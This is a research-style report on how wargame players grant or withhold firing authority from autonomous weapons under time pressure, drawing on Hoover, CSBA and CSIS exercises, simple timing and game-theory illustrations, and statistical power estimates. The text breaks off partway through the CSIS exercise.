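# How wargame players set and loosen autonomous engagement authority under time pressure

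## What does it mean to give a machine engagement authority in a wargame?

Engagement authority is permission to decide whether to fire a weapon at a particular target. Some weapons can now find, choose and attack targets by themselves, so commanders must decide how much of this authority to delegate to the weapon. Armed forces and research institutes study this choice partly through wargames, in which people play commanders or political leaders in an invented conflict. The players decide, among other things, whether a machine may open fire by itself, only with a person's approval, or not at all.

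There is little evidence about what those players chose, what led them to hand over more authority, and whether they later took it back. Few exercises are relevant, and most of their designers had other purposes. To interpret the results properly, readers need to know something about how such a game works and exactly what a player gives away.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion or game in which people make decisions in a fictional scenario. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, NATO Allied Command Transformation's guide for organisers, requires that players in any wargame make decisions, face an obstacle, and deal with the consequences. The obstacle may be a live opposing team, a scripted event, a shortage of resources, or bad information.

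Designers first write the scenario, which sets out who is in conflict, where, and with what forces. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), a study of how professional wargames fail, divides the people present into players, controllers and observers. The players usually sit in teams, each with a role such as a naval staff or a national government. In each round, called a move, they receive a situation, argue about it and record a decision. Burns writes in *War Gamers' Handbook* that players at the US Naval War College often enter their decision and reasons in a web form, which umpires and analysts then use.

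Adjudication comes next. Umpires or rules determine the results of the players' decisions, and those results feed into the next situation. Chess is the extreme case of rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules settle everything. In free adjudication, an experienced umpire judges the outcome. Many games mix the two methods. A seminar game, the loosest common format, has no formal adjudication, only a facilitator who leads the players through the likely consequences. A debrief follows the last move. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it essential to analysis because much of a game's value lies in how and why players reached a decision.

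The people who design and run a game about delegation may control what the enemy does. Some games have no enemy players, and the control team makes the enemy's moves without trying to win. NATO Allied Command Transformation notes that even when a separate team plays the enemy, the director may restrict its actions so that the game meets its objectives. If the enemy's missiles become faster in the third move, a designer may well have planned it. In that case, only the players' response to the faster missiles counts as an observation.

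In a computer simulation, software makes the decisions instead of people, and an analyst can repeat the run thousands of times. A simulation can show how many missiles get through under a given setting, but not whether a captain would choose that setting. The same objection applies to games in which language models play each other. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a set of simulated nuclear crises with three such models, and Panda and Reddie argue that the results are data about the models and offer little evidence of how people would behave.

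Survey respondents don't have to deal with the consequences of their answers. In a wargame, a teammate may object, the enemy may react, and the player has to carry on from there. Panda and Reddie think this arguably makes a wargame more realistic than a survey. But a researcher can ask a thousand survey respondents the same question in identical words, whereas no two wargames run alike. NATO Allied Command Transformation cautions against using wargames alone to predict anything. If four out of five teams delegate in one exercise, it does not follow that 80 percent of commanders would.

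### Which steps the machine takes over

Soldiers call the series of actions in an attack a "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. One way to divide it is into six steps. First, a sensor detects an object. A person or machine identifies it, then selects it as a target ahead of other candidates. Someone or something approves the shot, the weapon fires, and a person or machine assesses whether the shot worked and whether another is necessary. Engagement authority is the authority to approve the shot.

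Machines took over much of the other work in an engagement long ago. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, begins its history with an American torpedo of 1943 that listened for German submarines and steered itself towards them. By the late 1950s the SAGE air defence network could turn radar reports into tracks and show its operators which defences were in range. The operators still ordered the attack, so this kind of automation did not give the machine engagement authority.

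The autonomy setting determines what a weapon may do without a person. The table shows which tasks the person and the weapon usually handle under each of the three settings, though real weapons vary in the details.

| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Machine suggests, person checks | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
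| Select | Machine proposes | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Approve | Person, for each firing | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Fire | Machine or person, after approval | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Person, with the machine's data | Machine, while a person watches | Machine, if anything does |

Loosening means moving to the right in this table, towards more machine authority, and tightening means moving back to the left.

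On-the-loop weapons have been in service since the 1980s. The US Navy's Aegis system and the US Army's Patriot both have an automatic mode for air or missile raids too large for their crews to handle. CNAS stresses that both can return to human control quickly, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. CAPTOR, a deep-water mine the United States fielded in 1979, belongs in the right-hand column. Once in place and switched on, it listened for submarines, ignored surface ships, and was built to release a homing torpedo at a hostile submarine without human supervision.

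Engagement authority settings differ mainly in when the target is chosen. With a human in the loop, a person chooses the target before the weapon acts, whereas under looser settings a person activates the weapon and it selects the target later. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) point out in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the user therefore does not know, at the moment of activation, the specific target or when and where force will be applied. A player who delegates this authority is deciding about situations that have not yet come up.

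Official terms do not match the three settings neatly. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so it covers both the middle and right-hand columns. Yet the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, equates the same concept with "human out of the loop". There is no agreed international definition. A reader of an exercise report may therefore be unable to tell which of two quite different settings players had in mind when they "authorised autonomous weapons".

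Time pressure blurs the line further, because a supervisor who watches a weapon but cannot stop it before it fires is out of the loop, whatever the console displays. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses before Congress raised a related worry in September 2026. They said a human approval step may not secure control if AI shortens the time in which anyone can intervene. A faster enemy can therefore move a weapon from the middle column to the right-hand one without anyone changing its setting.

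### Permission to use a setting, and switching it on

A weapon may be able to run in a setting that its owners don't permit or that its crew doesn't switch on. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each attack.

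Permission is a political or senior command decision. In the United States its main instrument is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets general policy and a procedure by which senior officials accept or refuse new uses of autonomy. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often think it does. The superseded 2012 version, for example, permitted supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people in local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Even with that permission, a crew under attack still had to choose the automatic mode.

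These permissions can also change without any change to the equipment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

A wargame can assign the political decision and the operator's decision to different players, or leave one of the decisions out. Burns advises designers to pick a strategic, operational or tactical focus, because otherwise players at one level sit idle while those at another work. In a strategic game, a team of ministers may permit automatic fire without anyone playing the crew that would use it. In a tactical game, the crew may switch it on with permission already given by the scenario. Permitting automatic fire and switching it on are different acts of delegation.

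Two kinds of order connect the levels. Rules of engagement state when, where and against whom force may be used. Standing authority is permission given in advance that applies later without a new order, for example after a ship loses its link to headquarters. Players delegate authority when they grant this permission, even if the condition never arises and the weapon never fires.

### An illustration of time pressure

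Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away, and one officer has to approve every defensive shot, which takes 10 seconds each time. All the numbers in this example are invented and describe no real weapon. The missile arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, or about 22 seconds at 900. At either speed, the officer has time to approve a shot at a single missile.

If eight missiles come at once, the officer needs 80 seconds to approve all the shots, but has time for only six approvals before the slow missiles arrive, or two before the fast ones do. In general, the number of approvals that fit is the warning time (detection distance divided by missile speed) divided by the time per approval, rounded down. This overstates the number, because the defending missile also needs time to fly out. If every shot has to leave at least 10 seconds before impact, the officer can approve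 five against the slow missiles and one against the fast ones.

Putting the human on the loop removes the queue because the machine no longer waits for approval, but the officer may still not have time to supervise every shot. If checking a target and stopping a mistaken shot also takes 10 seconds, the officer can check only two of the eight fast missiles before they arrive, so the human is in effect out of the loop for the other six.

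Delegation is only one way to close the gap. Ignoring fly-out time, four officers working in parallel could approve shots at all eight fast missiles in 20 seconds. A radar that detected the missiles at 72 km would give one officer the full 80 seconds, and a commander could let a single approval cover the whole salvo. If the designer offers players none of these options, only a switch marked "automatic", the delegation recorded in the game is largely a result of its design.

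The players themselves seldom have to act within those seconds. Burns describes two ways of handling time. In a move-step game, the scenario jumps from one chosen moment to the next, and players get a fixed period to respond each time. In a running-time game, the scenario clock keeps a ratio to real time, for instance thirty real minutes to one day of the scenario. That ratio speeds the story up, whereas a missile attack would need it slowed down. So a team may spend half an hour discussing a choice for which the scenario allows 22 seconds, and its answer resembles a considered policy more than a reaction at a console. Unless the organisers also put a real deadline on the discussion, "players loosened under time pressure" can only mean that they loosened the machine's authority after learning that their characters had little time.

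### What would count as loosening

To show that players loosened engagement authority, an analyst needs a record of the original setting and of the change to it, and must know what triggered the change.

A team that chooses human on the loop in its first move has made a permissive choice, but it has not loosened anything, because there was no earlier setting to loosen. A player's remark in the debrief that the team "would have gone automatic" is not a change either. It is decent evidence of what that player thinks, and should be recorded separately from what the team did. The record also has to show who made the change, since a minister's permission and a crew's activation are different events.

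It is harder to identify what triggered a change in the authority setting. If the enemy speeds up and the communications link fails in the same move, analysts cannot tell from the setting alone which one led the team to change it. Reasons written down at the time of the decision help, although people do not always judge their own motives well. Having a second team play the same scenario without the faster enemy would help more, but any difference between the teams might still be due to the players.

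## Do players switch on automatic fire when a crisis overwhelms human crews?

When many teams play the same scenario, a difference between two groups of teams is less likely to result from who happened to be playing. The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, ran such a game about automatic fire at sea between 8 August 2023 and 19 November 2024 (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024, *AI GONE AWRY Game*). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) analysed the choices of 214 players in 48 teams. The players had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces or government.

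Most players seem to have switched the machine on but kept a person's approval for each shot. The evidence for this is a remark by one of the game's designers and a journalist's account of a later session, because the published analysis doesn't report how many players made each choice. It does compare teams that heard different things about how well the machine worked.

### The scenario and the overworked crews

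In the scenario, set in 2026, the United States announces new missiles for Taiwan, and China responds with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion. An American aircraft carrier and its escort ships sail to waters near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese maritime militia boats steer dangerously close to the American ships, while Chinese fighters fly over them and repeatedly lock on with their missile systems. A destroyer with a mechanical fault tries to return to port, and the militia boats crowd it. When a helicopter brings the destroyer extra security staff, the militia shoot at it with light weapons. Nobody is hurt, and the strike group's commander decides not to shoot back.

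In the slides shown to players of the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, sailors have too much to do and are also trying to keep track of what is going on around them. The existing crewed defences can't respond quickly enough to the growing number of air and sea threats. Commanders are struggling to manage several teams at once and to interpret their rules of engagement.

The designers wrote this overload into every team's scenario. No team played a version with rested crews or fewer boats, so the game cannot show whether overload made players more willing to allow automatic fire. It shows what they chose once they knew about the overload, which they did not experience themselves because they were planning the coming week at a table.

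The designers also supplied a possible remedy, a new AI-enabled defence system. It links all the ship-based defences of the strike group, ranks targets, tells friend from foe and reduces the number of people needed. It has passed every required test, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can run fully autonomously or with a human in the loop. According to the slides, full autonomy improves combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent because the system engages targets at a higher rate.

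That is a fairly small advantage. Suppose the system could engage 20 targets in a given period with a person approving each shot. A gain of 25 to 30 percent would raise that to 25 or 26. In the previous section's invented example, one officer had time to approve shots at only two of eight fast missiles, so automatic fire would have quadrupled the number engaged. Hoover's players gave up much less by keeping a person in the loop.

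### Seven orders to choose from

Each team played a committee of deputies, the second-ranking officials who prepare decisions for the President. The roles included the deputy national security adviser, the deputy secretaries of defence and state, and the commander of US forces in the region. The strike group's commander had asked for authority to use the new system. The President had to approve the request and wanted the committee's recommendation. The President's priorities, in order, were to protect the lives of American service members, minimise damage to the strike group, and avoid escalating the crisis with China.

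In the first move, the teams described how they wanted the crisis to end and selected orders from a list of seven.

| Order a team could select | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Fire at Chinese vessels close to the strike group with any weapon the commander thinks appropriate | When to fire |
| Hold fire unless fired upon | When to fire |
| Hold fire without the President's approval | Who must approve |
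| Put automated defences on auto-fire | The machine picks the target and decides to fire |
| Put automated defences on manual firing control | The machine picks the target, a person decides to fire |
| Leave both decisions to people | A person picks the target and decides to fire |
| Hold fire at all costs | Whether to fire at all |

Teams could select as many orders as they liked, so the percentages of teams choosing each order need not add up to 100. A team that selected only auto-fire gave the machine broad engagement authority, while a team that also selected "hold fire unless fired upon" presumably meant the machine only to return fire. A simple count of auto-fire selections would not distinguish between them.

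The list had no human-on-the-loop option, which is strange because crews on real ships have had supervised automatic modes for decades. A team that wanted such a mode had to choose between auto-fire, which was listed without mention of a supervisor, and manual control, which required approval for each shot.

No one played the crew that would have to set the system to one mode or the other as the boats closed in, so the results concern only political permission.

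### What the teams chose

The text of *Human vs. Machine* does not state what share of the human teams chose each firing mode. Its charts show how far the human teams differed from language models playing the same game. The Hoover Institution's archive record and its interview about the game do not give the shares either. Lamparth and colleagues say their data is in a public repository, so it may be possible to count the choices there.

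The closest thing to a published result is a comment by Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme and helped design the game. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, when the game had had about 300 participants, she gave the preliminary finding that people generally don't trust the AI and therefore hedge. They did not want a person to work without the AI's help, she said, but they preferred to keep some human oversight even if that made the defence less effective.

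The list of orders had no supervised automatic mode, so her vague description, "some human oversight," best fits manual firing control, in which the machine picks the target and a person decides whether to fire. Not every human team can have selected this order, because Lamparth and colleagues found that two of the three language models selected it more often than the human teams did. It is unknown whether the remaining teams gave the machine more authority or less.

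Schneider's summary is still useful because she had watched far more of these games than anyone else who has described them in public. But it is a general impression, and it would fit a game in which 60 percent of teams kept a person in the loop as well as one in which 95 percent did. Anyone worried about automatic fire would draw very different conclusions from those two results.

### The machine's accuracy and the crew's training

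The designers varied what teams were told about the system's accuracy and about how the system and its crew had been prepared, and assigned the versions at random. Some teams learned that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in testing, others that it had done so 95 to 99 percent of the time. In the basic version of the preparation, the system had gone through safety evaluation in simulations, every crew member had taken computer-based training, and some had practised on the system itself. In the thorough version, the evaluation had included stressful conditions very similar to the current ones, and the crew was well trained.

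Varying the two facts independently gives four versions of the briefing. The organisers also assigned people to groups at random, according to the Hoover Institution's *US-PRC Maritime Crisis Game* (2023), the notice for one of the first sessions. Enthusiasts for military technology were therefore less likely to cluster in the teams that heard about the better machine.

Neither fact had a detectable effect on the human teams. This is surprising because the gap in accuracy is large. The second move of the game refers to hundreds of incidents over three days. If the system assessed 300 incidents, it would get 3 to 15 wrong at 95 to 99 percent accuracy, and 45 to 90 wrong at 70 to 85 percent.

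A wrong assessment does not necessarily lead to a wrong shot. If the system mistook a fishing boat for an attacker, it could start a war, and if it overlooked a real attack, that could lead to the loss of a ship. The designers gave players a single accuracy figure that did not separate these errors. Even so, 45 mistakes in three days among armed ships with nervous crews ought to worry a committee more than 3 would.

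The players may have cared more about accuracy than this suggests. Each team heard only one of the two figures, and without the other for comparison, "70 to 85 percent" may not have sounded especially bad. A team that had already decided to have a person approve every shot could also expect that person to catch some of the mistakes, which makes accuracy less important to the decision.

Both accuracy figures may also have been too low. Up to 15 wrong assessments in 300 may be more than a cautious official would accept from a weapon that fires by itself. If hardly any team would have chosen auto-fire even at the higher accuracy, lowering the accuracy could not reduce the number much further. In that case, players were setting a very high standard for the machine rather than ignoring its error rate.

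### How large an effect could the game have missed?

Each team handed in one set of orders, so the sample here is 48 teams, not 214 people. If the random assignment divided them evenly, 24 teams heard the high accuracy figure and 24 the low one. Two groups of 24 will usually differ a little by chance even if accuracy has no effect. Analysts therefore ask how large a real effect must be for a comparison of this size to detect it reliably.

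The usual standard accepts a 5 percent risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and requires an 80 percent chance of detecting one that is. These two requirements correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. If about half the teams choose a given firing mode, the smallest difference that the game would reliably detect is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24) = 2.8 × 0.144 ≈ 0.40,

or 40 percentage points. The 0.144 is the typical size of a chance difference between the two groups. In terms of teams, the game would probably have picked up a real shift from 7 teams in 24 to 17 in 24.

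A smaller shift could easily have gone unnoticed. If 40 percent of teams would choose auto-fire with the less accurate machine and 60 percent with the more accurate one, a game of this size would detect the difference less than a third of the time, though most people would call that a big effect. The smallest difference the game could reliably detect is somewhat lower when few teams choose a mode, because there is less chance variation. If 10 percent of teams chose auto-fire at low accuracy, about 43 percent would have to choose it at high accuracy for the game to detect the difference reliably. The formula is only an approximation for groups this small, and stricter tests would need slightly larger differences.

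The effect of accuracy might also have depended on training. A committee could reasonably trust an accurate machine only if the crew knew how to use it. Testing this requires comparing the four versions of the briefing. Each version went to only about 12 teams, so the smallest difference that can be reliably detected between any two versions rises to about 57 points.

The result does rule out the possibility that most teams would accept auto-fire from an accurate machine and refuse it from an inaccurate one, since a difference that large should have shown up in the game. The teams also took account of what they read. In the second move, the designers randomly varied whether China seemed bent on escalation or content with the status quo, and this detectably affected the responses.

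The earlier conference version of *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, reported a tendency towards an effect of accuracy on human teams, but it was not statistically significant. That version had 107 participants in 21 teams, enough to reliably detect only a difference of about 60 points. The results table for the full 48 teams no longer mentions the tendency. This makes it look like chance, although a real effect of 10 or 15 points could also have faded as more teams played.

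### The session of autumn 2025

Hoover kept running the game after the dates in its archive, in a version that put players on the Chinese side. Keating (2026) describes a session held in Washington in autumn 2025 in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article for the news site Vox. Political staffers from both parties and China specialists played the vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and had to advise Xi Jinping.

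The situation mirrored the American version. US ships were gathering near Taiwan with unclear intentions. The Chinese naval commander asked for permission to turn on a new AI hub that could coordinate the defences of all the Chinese ships in the region and respond faster than any person. It had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. The players first decided whether to turn the system on, then whether to make it fully autonomous or keep a human in the loop.

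Keating's team turned the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire. According to the article, all the other groups also kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. Keating was a little less definite a month later in the podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), saying "I think everyone who played the game essentially decided" to keep a human in the loop.

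Keating concluded from the experience that a complicated crisis, with many ships nearby and unclear rules of engagement, gives people a strong incentive to hand some of the mental work to a machine, but that their trust in it has limits. This fits what the team did, which was to delegate finding and proposing targets but keep the engagement authority.

This is the clearest report of what players chose in any version of the game, and it was written by someone who was in the room. But it is one journalist's account of one session, and it does not include the number of groups that took part. That number matters because, with only a few groups, it could be chance that none chose full autonomy. For example, if a quarter of all such groups would choose it in the long run, there would be a 24 percent chance (0.75⁵) that none of five groups did.

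The change of sides suggests that the restraint is not limited to people playing American officials. But the players were Washington insiders playing Chinese commanders, so the session is weak evidence of how real Chinese commanders would choose.

### Why did they keep a person in the loop?

Schneider attributes the choice to a lack of trust. If players distrusted the machine because of its mistakes, teams told 95 to 99 percent should have been more willing to let it fire than teams told 70 to 85 percent. The game showed no sign of this, though it could have missed a difference of 20 or 30 points. Players may have objected to a machine deciding to fire, however well it performed. But Brookings' *Trust but verify* reports an experiment in which American troops' willingness to work with AI depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. Although soldiers deciding whether to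 work alongside a machine face a different question from officials deciding whether to permit its use, the experiment is a reason not to conclude that performance is irrelevant to trust.

The system was also new, and officials might refuse automatic fire from a machine on its first day in a crisis but accept it a year later. The training treatment partly tests this, because the thorough version included evaluation under conditions very similar to the current ones, and it made no detectable difference. But the designers told every team that nobody had used the system in a crisis before, and Keating's team heard that theirs was untested in combat. A fair test would give some teams a system with a good record in an earlier confrontation.

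Some of the restraint might come from the roles, since deputies answer to a president and think about diplomacy, whereas a captain thinks about the next missile. These roles don't make players reluctant to use force in general, as a related exercise shows. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a single game at George Mason University in December 2023, in which nine people played the deputies in a modified Hoover scenario. In the first turn they authorised the strike group to use lethal force to reach a stranded destroyer, but only as much as necessary and after trying non-lethal means where those could work. They later decided to escort merchant ships through the strait and warned China that they would regard an attack on an American satellite as an act of war.

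The George Mason players chose from a list of responses that ran from diplomacy to nuclear strikes but included no autonomous weapon. The game therefore shows that people in these roles will authorise killing, but not whether they would let a machine decide when to do it. An official may be willing to order an attack and still want a named officer to be responsible for each shot. Designers could test this by giving the Hoover scenario to teams playing the ship's officers and comparing their choices with the deputies'.

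The President's instruction to avoid escalation is an obvious possible explanation for teams avoiding auto-fire, but it came last of the three priorities. A team that strictly followed the ranking would put sailors' lives first, and the slides presented full autonomy as the more effective defence. That ought to have pushed teams towards auto-fire unless they thought, reasonably, that its mistakes would endanger the same sailors. Lamparth and colleagues removed the priorities from some of the language models' games but from none of the human teams' games, so the instruction's effect on people is unknown. Keating's experience gives this explanation some support. In the podcast with Anderson and colleagues, Keating said that people seem to regard handing control to a machine as an escalation in itself. Players who think so may avoid auto-fire even without a president's instruction.

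Habit could also explain some of this caution. In her interview with the Hoover Institution, Schneider said that American players of all kinds tend to hedge in the first move of a game by gathering intelligence, trying something covert and playing for time. In the published game, teams chose the firing mode in the first move, when they would have been cautious about almost anything. But Keating reported that the groups kept a human in the loop as the crisis grew worse, which suggests that habit wasn't the whole explanation, at least in that session.

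The options players were given may explain more than any of these. Manual firing control gave them nearly everything they needed. It relieved overworked crews by finding and ranking targets, left a person responsible, and gave up only the extra 25 to 30 percent in effectiveness that auto-fire offered. It was also the middle option between auto-fire and full human control, and a divided committee can usually agree on a middle option. A team could choose it without deciding how much it trusted the machine or how much danger the crews were in.

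If this is right, the restraint should weaken when the compromise becomes worse or disappears. Designers could test this by offering some teams only auto-fire or the existing crewed defences, which the scenario describes as too slow. They could also raise the advantage of full autonomy from 25 percent to 300 percent, which is closer to what happens when missiles arrive faster than an officer can approve shots. The published game did neither, so its players could always help the overwhelmed crews without letting the machine fire on its own.

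## Do players delegate more when the opponent acts faster?

The players in the Hoover game gave up little by requiring a person to approve each shot. They could give up much more against an opponent whose machines fire without human approval, and a common prediction is that commanders would then drop the requirement.

None of the exercises reviewed here recorded players changing an autonomy setting after they met a faster opponent. The prediction that players delegate more against a faster opponent rests mainly on an argument, though a few games are relevant to parts of it. In one series, a machine assigned forces for the players, and in another, some players did not know their rival's level of AI. The US Air Force has also measured how much time AI tools save its staff.

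### The argument from speed

The argument has four steps:

1. The opponent lets its machines fire without a person's approval, so they act sooner.
2. On one's own side, waiting for a person to approve each shot takes time.
3. The side that acts later loses forces that it could otherwise have kept.
4. A commander who wants to keep those forces therefore removes the approval step.

Even opponents of autonomous weapons accept much of this. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, which calls for a ban, concedes that some delay always separates an operator's command from its execution, and that removing the delay brings a tactical advantage. (It adds that an enemy can disrupt the link to the operator, which is a separate reason to loosen.)

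How much the delay matters depends on the fight. Ten seconds matter a great deal in a missile attack but hardly at all in a raid that a staff has spent six hours planning. Even where seconds decide who gets hit, a commander has other ways to recover the lost time, so the conclusion follows only if removing approval is the way with the fewest drawbacks. Players' choices could help test that assumption.

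Pressure to delegate can exist before the opponent is actually faster. NTI's *Risky Business* reports a warning by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory. He thought fear of such a defeat could give leaders of nuclear states a reason to automate even a first strike. If fear is enough to make a side delegate, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

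### When each side expects the other to loosen

Suppose two navies, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval or switch to automatic fire. The numbers below are invented. In each pair, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B, with higher numbers being better.

| | B keeps approval | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A loosens** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

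Both navies like mutual restraint best. If A is sure that B will keep approval, A keeps it too, because 4 is better than 3. But if A is sure that B will loosen, A loosens as well, because 2 is better than 0.

A will usually be unsure whether B will keep approval. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping it. Keeping approval is worth 4*p* to A on average, and loosening is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so keeping approval is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. If A puts the chance at 60 percent, it expects 2.4 from keeping approval and 2.6 from loosening, so it loosens. If B reasons the same way, both end up with 2 when they could have had 4, although neither wanted to attack the other or gain an edge.

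A faster opponent lowers the payoff for keeping approval against automatic fire, or is the reason it is only 0 in the table. If that payoff were 1, A would need to be only 50 percent confident in B's restraint. If it were 2.5, keeping approval would be A's better choice whatever B did, so the pressure to delegate would vanish. A navy might raise this payoff by gaining more time for approval, or with ships that can survive a first salvo.

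Reducing the reward for loosening alone doesn't have the same effect. If A got 1 instead of the table's 3 from loosening against a restrained B, the required confidence would fall to 40 percent, but A would still loosen if it was sure that B would. The pressure comes from the right-hand column, where A gets 2 for loosening and 0 for keeping approval. Lowering the 2 can therefore also remove the pressure. If two navies on automatic fire were likely to start a disastrous war by mistake, and both valued that outcome at −1, A would do better to keep approval and accept the 0.

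Game theorists call the structure in the table a Stag Hunt. If the 3 becomes a 5, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which A loosens even when it is certain that B won't. Inspections that convinced A of B's restraint would solve the problem in a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma A would only learn that it could take advantage of that restraint.

Analysts often assume the harsher game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing language models, uses it to model a race to deploy autonomous weapons, though it treats the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt. The Indian military think tank CLAWS (2026) also applies the Prisoner's Dilemma in arguing that such weapons push states towards escalation. The analysts chose the model in both cases, so neither work is evidence of how commanders value the outcomes. Human players could provide some evidence,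 because in a Stag Hunt their choices should depend on what they believe about the opponent, while in a Prisoner's Dilemma they should loosen engagement authority whatever they believe. A deterrence game run by the research organisation RAND bears more directly on whether those beliefs are accurate.

### Letting a machine assign the forces

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) describes three wargames about making decisions faster than an enemy. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a research institute in Washington, ran the games with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They explored a concept in which many small, often uncrewed units take over work from large ships and formations, and a machine quickly combines the small units for each task.

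All three scenarios take place around 2035. In the first, an American task force evacuates civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helps the government resist an overthrow. In the second, a regional power is attacking American allies. In the third and hardest, the task force must weaken a network of radars, missiles and air defences in Tanzania and Kenya during a larger war across the Indian Ocean.

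Two teams played the American side separately in each game, with forces of about equal total strength. The Traditional team planned much as a staff does today, choosing units and tactics itself. The Mosaic team had a command cell that set the strategy and three planning cells that worked with a program standing in for the future machine controller.

A planning cell entered each task with its place, timing, priority and acceptable risk, and chose which units to make available. The controller then held a kind of auction in which units "bid" for the tasks they could do well. It returned three plans, each scored for how good it was likely to be. The players picked one, and the control team calculated the results of the next two to six hours of fighting.

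CSBA measured how long teams took to issue orders, how many actions they started at once, and how many ways their forces could combine sensors, command posts and weapons. The Mosaic teams did better on all three measures, and only they achieved their objective in the third game. They also had more people in total than the Traditional team, which could explain some of the extra actions.

Players quickly accepted the controller and most of its plans. OR/MS Today's *Mosaic wargame series* (2019), an early account by the same three designers, describes their surprise at this. They had prepared in case players revolted against the whole arrangement. Instead, some players credited the controller with features its makers knew it didn't have.

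The rules encouraged this acceptance. A commander who disliked all three plans could not write a different one, only change the task orders and run the program again. Taking a long time to choose also reduced a force's effectiveness by as much as 40 percent, and in a few cases this penalty caused a larger and better force to lose. Players who accepted a plan quickly may have trusted it, or they may have just wanted to avoid the penalty.

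Clark and colleagues also blame the simplicity of the controller, which gave players little to analyse. But when a plan combined units in an unfamiliar way, players often questioned it and asked what each unit contributed. The program could not provide the explanations they wanted.

Designers could separate trust from convenience by mixing some bad plans in with the good ones. Something like this happened by accident at the US Army War College in July 2025. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a team that asked a language model for a plan early in a game. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised that the plan ignored limits on resources, but one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the model was only giving planning advice. However, the CSBA results don't rule out the same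 behaviour there.

None of this amounts to giving a machine engagement authority, because the CSBA controller decided which units to send on which task, not whether any of them fired at a particular target. A player who accepted a plan approved several hours of operations against an objective, but did not approve individual shots or choose who would. The concept assumes that units operate autonomously once tasked, but players could not choose how much autonomy to give them. A commander could accept every plan the controller proposed and still require a person to approve each shot, or write every plan by hand and use missiles that pick their own targets.

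The time pressure on players came from the designers' penalty, not from a faster opponent. CSBA scripted the enemy's actions, and the control team decided whether to change the script in response to what players did. Clark and colleagues recommend a live enemy team for future games, because without one they could not tell whether the Mosaic force's speed and complexity would confuse an opponent.

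The one reported change in delegation involved only people. By the third game, returning members of the Traditional team were leaving more of the tactics to the crewed units under them, which narrowed the gap in the number of actions. Then the fighting intensified and the team began losing forces. Its planners had to think harder about tactics, and the fifth turn took so long that they had no time left to plan the sixth. Pressure slowed the team, even though delay put it at a disadvantage. This is only one team, but the speed argument would have predicted that it would delegate more at that point.

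### A rival whose AI is unknown

The experiment in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* comes closer to the two-navies example because it varied what players knew about their opponent. CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran two tabletop exercises in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience.

The players made decisions for Green State, an invented nuclear power. Its treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them the same briefing except for the information about Purple's AI. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, which were about equal to Green's, and the other group learned that Purple had AI but not how extensively Purple used it. The designers had fixed Purple's moves in advance, without telling the players, so that the crisis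 got worse in each of three rounds.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 that covered diplomacy, information, military force and economic pressure, at six levels of severity. In the second round, Purple attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers. Players chose a military response and which part of Purple's "battle network" to hit, such as its sensors, communications or decision-support systems. Purple then launched much larger conventional strikes, some of them on Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites, and players had to respond again.

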